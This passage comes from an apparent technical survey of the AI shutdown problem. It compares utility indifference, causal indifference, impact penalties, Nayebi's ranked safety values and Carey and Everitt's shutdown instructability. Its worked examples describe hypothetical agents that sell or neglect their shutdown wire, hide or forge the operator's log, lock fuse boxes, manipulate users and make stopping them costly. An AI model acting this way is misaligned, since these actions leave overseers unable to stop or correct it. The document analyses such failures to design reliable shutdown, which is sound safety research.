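With q = 1/2, this formula ranks policies the same way as Carey and Everitt's. As q approaches 1, it becomes a variant of utility indifference, and the neglect gradually returns. With k at 100, the wire machine repairs its wire if q is below about 0.91, leaves it alone if q is between 0.91 and 0.99, and scraps it if q is above 0.99.

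Before the request, an agent with q = 1/2 works for the average of its two goals. Taylor expects it to gather resources and put off important decisions until it knows which goal it will have. This could lose a lot of value. Suppose the machine can light a furnace in the morning that raises the value of running from 10 to 12, but the furnace can't go out before evening, so a press would fail to stop the machine. The machine therefore leaves the furnace cold. It does this even if the operator presses only once in a thousand days, and gives up 2 on each of the other 999. Designers could set q to match how often presses come, but they would then need a larger k to keep the machine prepared for one.

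### What lies before the cut and what lies after it

The imagined request in the table was the operator's press. The designers could just as well have chosen the signal that the machine receives, which its software can read directly. The imagined signal would then already have arrived or failed to arrive, so whether the wire works would make no difference to what follows.

| First action | Cut at the operator's press | Cut at the signal received |
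|---|---|---|
| Leave the old wire | 0 | 10 |
| Repair it | 9 | 9 |
| Sever it | −89 | 9 |
| Scrap it for copper | −87 | 11 |

If the cut is at the received signal, the machine always stops in one imagined world and always runs in the other, so the penalty never applies. The values are the same as under utility indifference, and the machine sells its wire. It would still maintain the switch that turns off its power, because that switch comes after the cut. If the designers placed the cut at a junction box halfway along the wire, the machine would maintain the half on its own side and sell the other half.

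An agent of this kind protects the parts of the correction path after the cut and neglects the parts before it. A designer who wants the agent to keep the wire working should therefore place the cut at the operator's press or earlier. The formula looks the same wherever the cut is placed, and a designer can easily choose the location by accident when deciding which variable in the program to call H.

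Even a cut at the press gives the machine no reason to keep the operator informed. Suppose the operator decides whether to press by reading a log of what the machine is doing, and the machine can save 1 a day by switching the log off. Neither imagined world depends on why the operator pressed, so switching the log off adds 1 to every total in the left-hand column. The total for repairing the wire rises from 9 to 10 and is still the highest, so the machine repairs the wire and switches the log off.

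Suppose that running the machine for a day is worth 10 to the operator on half of all days and −30 on the other half. With the log, the operator stops the machine on exactly the bad days and gains an average of 5 a day. Without the log, every press gets through, but the operator can't tell good days from bad ones. The operator still presses on half of all days, but at random, and loses an average of 5 a day.

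The machine hides the log for the same reason the earlier machine sold its wire, and a saving of a thousandth of a unit would be enough. It isn't trying to avoid being stopped, since it would gain nothing from fewer presses. Carey and Everitt give a similar counterexample, in which an agent earns a small bonus by manipulating its operator, who then fails to ask for shutdown half the times they would want it. Under both utility indifference and causal indifference, the agent takes the bonus, whatever its size. Carey and Everitt therefore add a separate requirement, called vigilance, that the human asks for shutdown when it is needed.

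A causally indifferent machine also has no reason to make even a small effort to warn the operator of a dangerous fault it notices, unless the warning would improve one of its two imagined days. Thorstad dropped the ban on causing shutdown requests because he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

### Bad bets and locked fuse boxes

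Taylor's own objections concern what the agent predicts. In both imagined worlds, something outside the agent sets the request, so the agent can't use the operator's intentions to predict whether a press will come. Suppose the machine sees the operator reach for the button, which makes a press 99% likely. A bystander offers it a bet that gains it 5 if no press comes and loses it 3 if one does, in units that count towards both rewards. The bet adds 5 to one term of the objective and subtracts 3 from the other. The machine weights the two requests equally, so it accepts, although it will lose 2.92 on average. Equal weights are right for this operator over the year as a whole, but the machine keeps them even after seeing the operator reach for the button, so anybody with ordinary beliefs could repeatedly win bets against it.

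The other objection, which Taylor credits to Yudkowsky, is more serious. Suppose the operator tries to stop the machine on half of all days and cuts the power at a fuse box if pressing the button has no effect. In the imagined world without a request, the button stays up even when the operator pushes it. The operator then goes to the fuse box on those days, so the machine's expected normal reward is only 5. Leaving both the wire and the fuse box alone is worth 5, because the operator uses the fuse box whenever the old wire fails to transmit a press. If locking the fuse box lowers a plan's value by 1, then repairing the wire and locking the fuse box is worth 8. No other plan is better, so the machine does both. The button now works perfectly, but the operator has no other way to stop the machine if the button fails.

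In Taylor's example, people would resort to bombs, so the agent manipulates them psychologically to prevent it. The designers could tell people not to resist when the button fails, but Taylor calls this "both brittle and unrealistic". Holtman's planning world had a similar fault. Taylor traces both problems to the blank side of the die. The agent ignores almost everything that will really happen, so it has strange beliefs about how people's behaviour correlates with the button's state. Taylor would prefer a method that doesn't rely on this kind of counterfactual, but was unsure whether one exists.

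### Moving the cut further upstream

The fuse box problem comes from separating the operator's wish from the press. Placing the cut at the wish would largely remove the problem, since an operator who doesn't want to stop the machine has no reason to visit the fuse box. The machine would also have a reason to keep the operator's path to the button clear, because everything between the wish and the shutdown would come after the cut. But the machine's bets would shift from the press to the wish, so it would no longer treat its own smoke as evidence about whether the operator wanted it to stop.

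*Stop button: towards a causal solution*, an online proposal, places the cut at the wish in this way. One commenter imagines an AI that is setting up something lethal when horrified humans begin to want it shut down. The AI locks every door that leads to its button, because its goal is for the case in which an outside intervention makes people want a shutdown, and these people want one because of what they have seen.

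This objection applies if the agent can tell an ordinary wish from an imposed one and prepares only for the imposed kind. Taylor's hidden die prevents this for a button, because the agent sees the button go down but can't tell why, so it has to treat every press as one that counts. A concealed mechanism that pushes a button is easy to build, but nobody has one that secretly gives a person a wish. A cut at the wish would therefore have to exist only in the agent's model of people, and its protection would depend on how good that model was.

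The log would still come before the cut, since the operator reads it before forming a wish. To make the machine look after the log, the designers would have to go back another step and make the imagined event the machine doing harm. They would then have to define harm. A machine that could apply their definition correctly could stop without waiting for anyone to read a log, and if the definition was wrong, the machine would prepare its operator to notice the wrong things.

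*A shutdown problem proposal* keeps the two imagined worlds but doesn't add their values together. It divides the AI into two subagents, one planning for an unpressed button and the other for a pressed one. Each can veto any action, in which case the AI takes a default action. Everitt commented that the proposal seems closely related to Taylor's idea. For the wire machine, suppose the default is to leave the wire alone. The subagent that expects no press vetoes the repair, which would lower its score from 10 to 9. The subagent that expects a press vetoes the sale of the copper, which would lower its score from −10 to −98. Unless they strike a bargain, the machine keeps its old wire and one press in ten still fails. The vetoes prevent sabotage, but they also prevent any maintenance that would lower either subagent's score.

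### Giving the button a value of its own

Designers could instead keep the payment from utility indifference and make the condition of the button part of the agent's goal. The usual tool is an impact penalty, which changes the objective from U to

$$U - \lambda\,\delta(W, w'),$$

where W is the variable to protect, w′ is a reference value, δ measures the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let W be the share of presses that would reach the wire machine's power switch, and let λ be 100.

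| First action | Reference: the wire as found (0.9) | Reference: a perfect wire (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the old wire | 10 | 0 |
| Repair it | −1 | 9 |
| Sever it | −79 | −89 |
| Scrap it for copper | −77 | −87 |

If the reference is the wire's present condition, the penalty stops the sale of the copper but also applies to repairs, which also change the wire. If the reference is a perfect wire, the totals are the same as under causal indifference with the cut at the press, and the machine repairs the wire, though as before only if the penalty is above 10.

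The two machines have the same totals in this table but can behave differently when somebody works on the wire. The penalty gives the machine the instrumental control incentive that Carey described, so the machine defends its wire against outside interference. This is useful if mice are gnawing the wire, but less so if a technician needs to disconnect a working wire for a day's inspection. With only the backup in place, 98 presses in 100 would fail, so the machine with the penalty would lose 98 that day. Switching itself off would not avoid the loss, because the penalty depends on the wire and not on whether the machine is running. The machine would therefore give up almost 98 to keep the technician away.

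A causally indifferent machine would also rather keep its wire, but it can safely switch itself off for the day instead. It then earns no normal reward and avoids the penalty for running on. Its total falls from 10 to 0, so it would give up at most 10 to prevent the inspection. It still has a reason to obstruct a technician, but a much weaker one. Under causal indifference, the wire has value only as a means of stopping the machine, so the machine can accept a missing wire when it is already off.

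Measuring an impact is also difficult. To apply a penalty on W in each particular case, the designers must know what would have happened under the baseline. Carey notes that they can avoid this by comparing probability distributions, which experiments can measure. But a distribution can stay the same while its connection with the operator disappears. Suppose stop signals arrive on 45% of days with the old wire, and the designers penalise any change in that rate. A machine that sold its wire and generated its own stop signals at random, often enough to keep the rate at 45%, would incur no penalty.

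### Ranking the switch above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi puts access to the switch into a ranked set of values. (*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead modifies whatever single goal an agent already has.) Nayebi's basic setting is a version of the off-switch game in which neither side sees everything. The assistant sends a message and then makes one of three moves. It can disable the off switch and act, wait for the human's decision, or turn itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or turns it off. The assistant has five separate utilities:

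1. Deference is +1 if the assistant waits, and −1 if it acts at once or turns itself off.
2. Switch access is minus the size of the expected change in whether the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the assistant says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution is minus the average change in a chosen set of other goals that the assistant could have pursued.
5. Task reward is the ordinary usefulness of the outcome, which never exceeds a bound B in size.

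The assistant maximises the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, with weights that fall from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. Nayebi requires gaps between them:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c|}\,\alpha_5,$$

where |c| is the size of the smallest possible loss of caution. If B is 10 and |c| is 0.5, the weights 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 are enough. Waiting instead of acting then gains 146 in deference, and the most it could lose through truthfulness, caution and the task together is 145. Nayebi proves that under these conditions the best policy always waits, tells the truth, keeps its impact to a minimum, and only then pursues the task.

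The theorem shows that the assistant defers to a working switch, but it leaves open whether the assistant would keep the switch working. The weight on switch access, $\alpha_2$, doesn't appear in any of the three gaps. The proof first shows that the assistant waits, and then that waiting never disables the switch. None of the three moves lets the assistant repair the switch's wiring or sell it. The rules of the game also send the assistant to an off state whenever the human chooses to turn it off, so the switch always works.

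The switch utility would need correction before it could help with the wire machine. Nayebi calls a switch functional if an "agent-off" state results when the assistant waits and the human then decides to turn it off. But the definition of "agent-off" already includes every state reached this way, so a switch with no wire would count as functional, and the utility would be 0 whatever the assistant did. The designers would have to define "off" independently, for example as the power being cut.

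The utility also penalises any change in the switch, including an improvement. With a corrected definition of "functional" and the weights above, scrapping the wire would lose 0.88 × 43 and come to about −27, so the machine wouldn't do it. But repairing the wire would also lose 0.1 × 43 and come to 4.7, compared with 10 for leaving it alone. The designers could reward a working switch instead of penalising change. Repairing would then be worth 9 + 43 = 52 and leaving the wire alone 10 + 0.9 × 43 = 48.7, so the machine would repair it. A high enough rank for the switch would also raise again the concern of Soares and colleagues that an agent might spend its resources checking that it can still shut down.

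Nayebi extends the theorem to assistants that learn their five utilities imperfectly. The probability of acting without approval, lying or causing an avoidable impact is at most a constant times the total error. For the weights above, the constant is about 3, so a total error of 0.01 allows a failure probability of up to about 3%. An error of 0.01 is small for a score that ranges over more than 300 units, but wider gaps between the weights would allow a larger error for the same bound on failure.

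The version for many rounds is much more restrictive. It allows the assistant to create subagents, which inherit the five utilities by construction. It also requires each safety margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where γ is the discount factor and $B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$. The margin for caution is always less than $\alpha_4$, and $B_{\max}$ is always more than $4\alpha_4$ because the first three weights are larger than $\alpha_4$. The requirement can therefore be met only if γ is below 1/9, which means the assistant must value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Reinforcement learners commonly use discount factors of 0.9 or more. Wider gaps between the weights can't raise this limit, because they also increase $B_{\max}$. The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. Over ten rounds,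 it multiplies the error by more than 400 million at any discount factor the theorem allows.

The guarantee also assumes that nobody tampers with the five utilities. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether a hacked agent will ever violate the safety conditions, though checking a limited number of future steps is feasible.

Nayebi's result that the assistant benefits people also assumes that shutdown does no harm on average and that the human turns the assistant off whenever letting it act would be worse. In one of Nayebi's examples, the off switch works and the assistant defers perfectly, but the human approves every action and never uses the switch. Each approved action is worth −2, when stopping would have been worth −1.

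## What does shutdown instructability require, and which faults does it cover?

In Nayebi's last example, the human is worse off because they never use a working off switch. A definition that protects people therefore has to cover the human as well as the agent. Carey and Everitt proposed such a definition, shutdown instructability, in 2023. An instructable agent stops when asked and ensures that the human asks whenever continuing is worse than stopping. Stopping it must also do no harm on average.

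The definition uses the diagram D1 → H → D2 → S → U, where U is the human's utility. A neutral outcome, such as having no machine at all, has zero utility. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing D1 and D2, and Carey and Everitt call it beneficial if $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \ge 0$. This standard is modest because it allows very bad outcomes if good ones offset them on average. Anyone averse to that risk has to include the aversion in U.

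### The three conditions

Obedience is the condition

$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1.$$

The agent is certain to stop if something outside the model sets the request to "shut down". S records whether the agent and its subagents have actually stopped, so an agent that tries to stop and fails is disobedient.

A designer still has to decide what counts as stopping. Carey and Everitt point out that unplugging a simple system is enough, but abruptly switching off one that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. A system that has handed its work to other agents may also keep acting through them. Ideally, Carey and Everitt say, a shutdown ends the agent's influence on the world and responsibly returns control to the user.

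Vigilance concerns the human. Write $pa^H$ for the information on which the human bases the request, and $U_{S=0}$ for the utility the human would have had if the agent had stopped. The human is vigilant if

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \;\Longrightarrow\; H=0.$$

A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they can see, the outcome would be worse on average if the agent continued than if it stopped. Carey and Everitt let a variable C be 0 when the human is vigilant and 1 otherwise. The agent ensures vigilance if $P^{\pi}(C=0)=1$.

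A human can be vigilant and still request shutdown more often than necessary. Someone who requests it every day is vigilant even if they know nothing about the agent, and better information mainly lets them ask less often. The two averages depend on what the agent will actually do, so a human who lets a harmful agent run because they wrongly trust it may fail the condition. For the same reason, a human doesn't need to request shutdown if the agent is about to stop anyway.

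Caution is the condition

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0.$$

The caution requirement is meant to keep the agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose the wire machine routes the cellar's drainage pumps through its own power supply, so that stopping it floods the cellar and loses the operator 20. It then runs in a way that loses the operator 8 a day. The operator knows all this but leaves the machine running, because −8 is better than −20. The machine would stop if asked, and the operator is vigilant, but the machine isn't cautious.

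Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that people can always shut down without loss. The formula is weaker, because it only requires that shutdown cause no loss on average across all situations. Suppose that on nine days in ten the agent has produced goods worth 3 by the time anybody might stop it, and that on the tenth day stopping it would cause a loss of 27. The average is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 27 = 0, so the agent counts as cautious, even though stopping it on the tenth day would cause a large loss.

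### Why the human doesn't lose on average

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The proof sorts the situations the human might face, each described by the information x available at the time. Let A be the set of situations in which the human would do better if the agent stopped. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] &= \sum_{x\in A} P^{\pi}(x)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U\mid x] + \sum_{x\notin A} P^{\pi}(x)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U\mid x]\\
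&\ge \sum_{x\in A} P^{\pi}(x)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}\mid x] + \sum_{x\notin A} P^{\pi}(x)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}\mid x]\\
&= \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \;\ge\; 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first sum covers the situations in A, where a vigilant human is certain to ask for shutdown and an obedient agent is certain to stop, so the human gets exactly what stopping would give. The second sum covers the remaining situations, where the human does at least as well as with a stopped agent, because otherwise those situations would belong to A. The total is therefore at least the average value of stopping, which caution guarantees is not negative.

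The argument also implies that A is empty for an instructable agent. If the agent is certain to stop in some situation, stopping it can't be an improvement there. Equivalently, no situation the human can recognise ever arises in which they would have done better, on average, with the agent switched off.

Carey states in the thesis version of the result that an obedient and cautious system is guaranteed not to harm a vigilant overseer. This guarantee holds only on average. A vigilant overseer who sees a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 30 will let the system run, and will sometimes lose 30.

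### What each condition guards

Vigilance covers faults in everything that leads up to the request, including what the human sees and how the agent treats them. Obedience covers faults between the request and the shutdown, including those in the button, the wire, the power switch and any subagents. Caution protects the human's position after a shutdown.

The wire machine can break each of them separately. As before, a day's running is worth 10 to the operator on half of all days and −30 on the other half. An operator with the log presses on exactly the bad days, while one without it presses on half of all days at random. The table shows only the operator's gains and losses.

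| What the machine does | Chance that a press stops it | Is the operator vigilant? | Average value of stopping | Operator's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wire, keeps the log | 1 | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Leaves the old wire, keeps the log | 0.9 | Yes | 0 | 3.5 |
| Scraps the wire, keeps the log | 0.02 | Yes | 0 | −9.7 |
| Repairs the wire, hides the log | 1 | No | 0 | −5 |
| Repairs the wire, keeps the log, takes over the pumps | 1 | Yes | −20 | −5 |

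Only the machine in the first row is instructable. Repairing the wire is the only treatment that makes the machine obedient. Hiding the log breaks vigilance because an operator who can't tell the days apart expects a loss from letting the machine run and so should press every day, but this one presses on only half of them.

The old wire doesn't meet the definition, although the operator still gains 3.5 a day from the machine. Instructability is sufficient but not necessary for benefit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* similarly proves that an agent can harm people while meeting the criteria of Soares and colleagues, or help people while violating those criteria.

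That paper assumes vigilance and caution instead of making the agent responsible for them. Nayebi defines caution by the value of shutting down in the state where the game begins, so nothing the assistant does can make its shutdown worse, and the case of the machine with the pumps could not arise. The original definition requires the agent to ensure vigilance, and caution also depends on the agent's early actions.

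Carey and Everitt compare their conditions with the four informal criteria of corrigibility. Obedience covers the first criterion's requirement to help with shutdown. It also covers the third and fourth criteria, on repairing safety measures and keeping new agents correctable, because a request has to reach everything that S includes. The first criterion also requires an agent to let people alter it, whereas this definition covers only a single yes-or-no instruction to shut down. Carey and Everitt expect that solving this case would do much to solve the general one, since a system that is already off is unlikely to resist further correction.

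The other difference is who is responsible for repairs. Soares and colleagues want the agent to fix or report a broken button, whereas obedience requires only that the button works, whoever maintains it. A machine that neglects its wire can therefore be obedient if a technician looks after the wire, but not if the machine sells each replacement the technician installs.

### Requests that never come

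Carey and Everitt also define a weak version. It keeps vigilance and caution but replaces obedience with

$$P^{\pi}(S \neq 0,\ H=0) = 0,$$

which means that the agent never keeps running after a request that the human actually makes. Under the strong version it must also stop after requests that the human would never normally make.

To see the difference, suppose that the stop signal goes to the machine's software instead of its power supply, and that the software can also read the log and obeys a press only on bad days. The operator also presses only on bad days, so every press stops the machine, and the machine is weakly instructable. But do(H=0) sets a press on every day, and the machine would then stop only half the time. Someone watching the machine with this operator wouldn't notice the fault unless another person pressed the button on a good day.

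The benefit proof goes through for the weak version too, because it needs the agent to stop only after requests that arise in practice. The extra strength matters if the operator's wishes or habits change. Carey and Everitt say that anything weaker than their full definition would leave possible worlds in which the human suffers because they failed to control the agent. (They make this precise with a property called non-obstruction.)

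The same reasoning explains the requirement of probability 1. With the old wire, one press in ten fails, and the operator comes out ahead only because the loss on a bad day is 30. If the loss were more than 100, the operator would be better off without the machine. With a wire that failed on one press in a million, the threshold would be 10 million. At any failure rate above zero, a large enough disaster would outweigh the benefits, and an overseer may not know in advance how bad the worst day could be. Real equipment can't achieve probability 1, though, so in practice somebody has to judge which disasters are plausible.

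Thorstad, by contrast, defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because different responses to a request may be desirable in different circumstances. In the version that matters for his argument, an agent must stop when asked if its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. If the bad days were the catastrophic ones, the machine that ignores presses on good days would meet this requirement. It fails Carey and Everitt's, which demands obedience without exception. Their rule is safer if the machine might misread the log, while Thorstad's leaves more room for agents that have good reason to finish a task.

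### A chatbot that does the opposite

The chatbot that Carey and Everitt use as their running example shows how an agent can serve people well without being under their control. Each user either values the conversation (L=1) or would rather it ended (L=0), with equal probability. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user (m=1) or not (m=0). The user then sends a request

$$h = m \oplus l,$$

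where ⊕ means that h is 1 if exactly one of m and l is 1. Without manipulation, h equals l, so users ask to stop exactly when they want to. Manipulation reverses the request. The chatbot then decides whether to carry on (s=1) or stop (s=0), and the user's utility is

$$u = s(2l-1).$$

Continuing the conversation is worth 1 to a user who values it and −1 to one who doesn't. Stopping is worth 0 to both, so every policy is cautious.

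| Before the request | After the request | Obedient? | Is the user vigilant? | User's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone | Obeys | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Leaves the user alone | Does the opposite | No | Yes | −1/2 |
| Leaves the user alone | Always carries on | No | Yes | 0 |
| Manipulates | Obeys | Yes | No | −1/2 |
| Manipulates | Does the opposite | No | Yes | 1/2 |

The policy in the first row respects the user and obeys. It stops for everyone who dislikes the conversation and continues for everyone else, so half of the users gain 1 and the rest get 0. The policy in the last row gives each user the same result as the first, because it inverts each request and then does the opposite of what the user asks, and the two reversals cancel out.

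Only the first of these two policies is shutdown instructable. The manipulated user in the last row technically counts as vigilant under the definition, because the chatbot always stops when stopping is better and no request is needed. The second policy is ruled out because it is disobedient, since the chatbot is certain to carry on if something sets the request to "shut down".

A chatbot trained to prolong conversations might ignore requests to end them, as in the third row. Its users' average utility is exactly 0, which is enough for Carey and Everitt to call the chatbot beneficial, even though half the users are stuck in a conversation they want to leave.

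The manipulative policy does have a weaker property that they call shutdown alignment. An agent is shutdown aligned if, in every situation x that can arise,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid x] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid x] \;\Longrightarrow\; P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid x)=1.$$

A shutdown-aligned agent stops whenever stopping would be better for the human, whether or not the human asks. It may also stop too often. The first step of the benefit proof shows that every instructable agent is shutdown aligned, and the remaining steps show that any agent that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial.

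Shutdown alignment is attractive in practice because it doesn't require constant human supervision, as instructability does. An aligned agent could work unattended, acting on what it had learned about the human's values from earlier interactions or other data. But the human's safety then depends on the agent's estimate of those values. For example, if a user enjoyed the conversation but had to leave for a reason the chatbot's model didn't include, the manipulative chatbot would keep talking after the user asked to stop.

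Reversing requests works only because the chatbot can predict exactly what its manipulation does. If the manipulation worked on only nine users in ten, some users who wanted to leave would ask to leave in the normal way, and the chatbot would carry on. The average for users who dislike the conversation would fall from 0 to −0.1, so the policy would no longer be shutdown aligned. The average over all users would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, while the respectful policy would still give 0.5.

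Carey and Everitt prove that a cautious, shutdown aligned agent must be at least weakly instructable if three further conditions hold: it doesn't always shut down, its own decision determines whether it shuts down, and it can never rule out that shutting down is the better option when the human has asked for it or isn't vigilant. An agent that is unsure what the human wants has to let them give an accurate instruction, and must then follow it. The result establishes only weak instructability because the agent needs to obey only the commands a vigilant human would give.

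### What an instructable agent may still do

Carey and Everitt's definition forbids less than the second criterion of Soares and colleagues, which rules out manipulation and deception. An instructable agent may influence the human's mood, preferences, or instructions about matters other than shutdown, as long as it also does enough good that a vigilant human would let it continue. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The agent might even manipulate a careless human into being vigilant, if its other actions made up for the harm.

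They argue that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information, which still rules out the most worrying kind of manipulation. This holds for some cases. An agent that could make shutdown harmful enough to frighten its operator would probably fail caution. If the agent were bluffing, and the operator let it do more harm than a shutdown would have done, the operator would not be vigilant.

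But the claim seems too strong for withheld information. Suppose a good day is now worth 40 to the wire machine's operator and a bad day is still worth −30. With the log, the operator stops the machine on bad days and gains 20 a day on average. The machine then repairs its wire and hides the log. Running it without the log is worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 30 = 5 a day, which is better than the 0 from stopping it, so the operator never presses. The operator is vigilant, the machine is obedient, and stopping it does no harm. The machine is therefore shutdown instructable, even though hiding the log let it avoid shutdown on half of all days and lowered the operator's average gain by 15 a day.

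A forged log showing a good day every day would have the same effect. The operator would believe that the machine was earning 40 a day, but the formula uses the true average of 5, which is still better than stopping. *Corrigibility Transformation* summarises vigilance as keeping the human informed enough to request a shutdown when it would be beneficial. The formula is weaker because it evaluates the request using whatever information the human has. It does prevent deception so harmful that the human would do better on average with no agent running.

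Shutdown instructability also allows the agent to cause a shutdown. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to get the button pressed, but a vigilant human may ask for shutdown as often as they like, for any reason. An agent that goaded its operator into pressing the button every morning could be instructable, and so could one that switched itself off each day before doing any work. The three conditions don't require the agent to be useful, so designers have to get usefulness from whatever goal it pursues within them.

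### Testing behaviour instead of motives

Utility indifference and its relatives change the agent's reasons for acting, but don't settle what it will do to the wire or the log. Shutdown instructability constrains what happens, whatever the agent's reasons, so neither guarantees the other. The causally indifferent machine that hid its log had no incentive to influence the press, but it wasn't instructable, because its operator then failed to press the button when it mattered. A utility indifferent machine would be instructable if repairing the wire and keeping the log both happened to raise its score slightly, even though it was indifferent to whether the button was pressed.

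Carey and Everitt chose a behavioural definition because behaviour is easier to test than intent. The tester doesn't need access to the agent's internals, and doesn't have to assume that the agent maximises a utility function or has any other particular design. Soares and colleagues say that an agent should not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive, which is a statement about intentions, though they phrase their formal conditions in terms of incentives. Formalising that statement directly would require a definition of intent, an approach that Carey and Everitt accept has some intuitive appeal.

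However, an agent can satisfy the definition for the wrong reasons. An ordinary maximiser is shutdown instructable if its perfect wire runs through the locked steel conduit and its operator has a log that it can't touch. The definition doesn't distinguish this machine from one that has no incentive to interfere. The strong form of obedience helps only a little, because it covers requests that are never made but not damage to the conduit. The two approaches therefore seem to work better as complements. A behavioural test shows whether control holds under the present arrangements, and an analysis of incentives gives some idea of whether it will survive a change in them.

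Carey and Everitt also say that an agent is instructable only relative to a particular human and interaction. If a trainee who doesn't read the log replaces the wire machine's operator, the machine can stop being instructable even though its software hasn't changed. An agent certified as instructable with one team of overseers may therefore not be instructable with another.

Testing has limits even for obedience. If a tester presses the button 1,000 times and the machine stops every time, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In the original example, a 0.3% failure rate would cancel the operator's average gain if the loss on a bad day were about 3,300. Vigilance and caution are harder to check because both formulas contain U, the human's true utility, so a tester would have to know what the operator really values before testing either condition.

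## Which algorithms produce shutdown instructable agents, and under what assumptions?

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference and causal indifference each produce an instructable agent if the setting is favourable enough. They also propose an algorithm that imposes obedience, vigilance and caution directly. For this algorithm, the setting only has to allow some policy that meets all three conditions, but somebody has to specify what the human values.

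### Utility indifference

For utility indifference, Carey and Everitt again use a shutdown reward that penalises running on by k. They then make four assumptions:

1. The human is vigilant under every policy whose first action is the best one for the normal reward, averaged over the cases without a request.
2. After any such first action, the agent still has some way of choosing its second action that would make it stop after every request people actually make.
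3. Both requests have a positive probability under every policy.
4. Stopping does no harm on average under any policy.

If all four hold, some value of k makes the agent weakly shutdown instructable, so that it obeys every request people actually make.

Because these assumptions include vigilance and caution, the proof only has to show that an agent that can still stop will choose to. It will if k is large enough, since the compensation term is already fixed when the agent picks its second action.

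The wire machine violates the assumption that the agent can still obey after its first action. Its best first action is to sell the wire for copper, which is worth 11, while leaving the wire alone is worth 10. Once the wire is sold, 98 in 100 button presses fail. The machine's second action has no effect, because the operator stops this machine by cutting its power. The result therefore doesn't apply to the neglected button, the fault that most needed fixing. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this, and say that utility indifference needs an agent that can obey regardless of how it behaved earlier.

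A machine that can switch itself off is in a better position. Suppose the stop signal goes to the machine's software, which then decides whether to run, and k is 200. If the machine has sold its wire, the operator has pressed on nearly half of the days without a signal. Running is too risky, so the machine stays off and earns only the 1 from the copper. With the old wire, the chance of a lost press on a silent day is 1/11. The expected penalty for running is about 18 and the expected gain is about 9, so the machine again stays off, and earns nothing. With a repaired wire, silence means that nobody has pressed, so the machine can run and earn 9. It therefore repairs the wire, which is now useful on days without a press because the machine can use it to learn when it may run. If k were 50, the machine would leave the old wire in place and run on silent days, and one press in ten would still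 fail.

The assumption that both requests are possible allows one of them to be extremely rare. If the operator pressed the shutdown button on all but one day in a million, an indifferent agent would still choose its first action based only on what would happen on that one day. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson raises a similar worry about Elliott Thornley's proposal that agents choose as though they could not affect how long they will go on acting. Hudson argues that very unlikely events can then dominate the agent's choices, which may make it perform badly or resist correction. This criticism also applies to the utility indifference that Carey and Everitt analyse, though Hudson doesn't direct it at them.

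### Causal indifference

Causal indifference assumes only that some obedient policy exists and that, once k is large enough, every optimal policy keeps the human vigilant and is cautious. The agent no longer has to be able to obey after every possible first action, because the method gives it a reason to choose one that leaves it able to stop. The two requests no longer need positive probability, because the method sets each by intervention. Using interventions also makes the agent fully instructable rather than weakly so, because the method scores it under do(H=0), the intervention that defines obedience.

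The wire machine has an obedient policy, which is to repair the wire. To show that it will choose such a policy, Carey and Everitt take k to be larger than

$$\frac{\max(2\eta,\,1)}{P^{\pi}(S\neq 0 \mid do(H=0))}$$

for every disobedient policy π, where η is the size of the best normal reward available. The best normal reward is 11, from selling the copper, and the smallest failure probability is 0.1, from the old wire. The formula therefore gives 220, although anything above 10 is enough in this case.

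The proof relies on a smallest nonzero failure probability. Carey and Everitt guarantee one by giving every variable in their models a finite number of values. Suppose instead that the machine can buy wire of any quality, and that a wire that loses a share p of presses is cheaper than a perfect one by √p. The machine then picks the p that minimises kp − √p, which is 1/(4k²). With k at 100, it buys a wire that loses one press in 40,000. It buys a better wire as k increases, but never a perfect one at any finite k.

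Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose what amounts to an infinite k. They give the shutdown instruction lexical priority over the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for evading a shutdown. An agent that gave reliability the same priority would buy the perfect wire. If nobody sold one, it would give up its whole task for the smallest improvement in its wire, or stay off. Benavoli and colleagues also argue that whether the human prefers shutdown has to depend on what they have just asked for. Otherwise, the value of shutting down is a fixed amount added to the value of the task, and they show that no agent can then be both useful and reliably easy to shut down. The indifference methods already have this dependence, since they use one reward for each request.

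### An operator who doesn't ask

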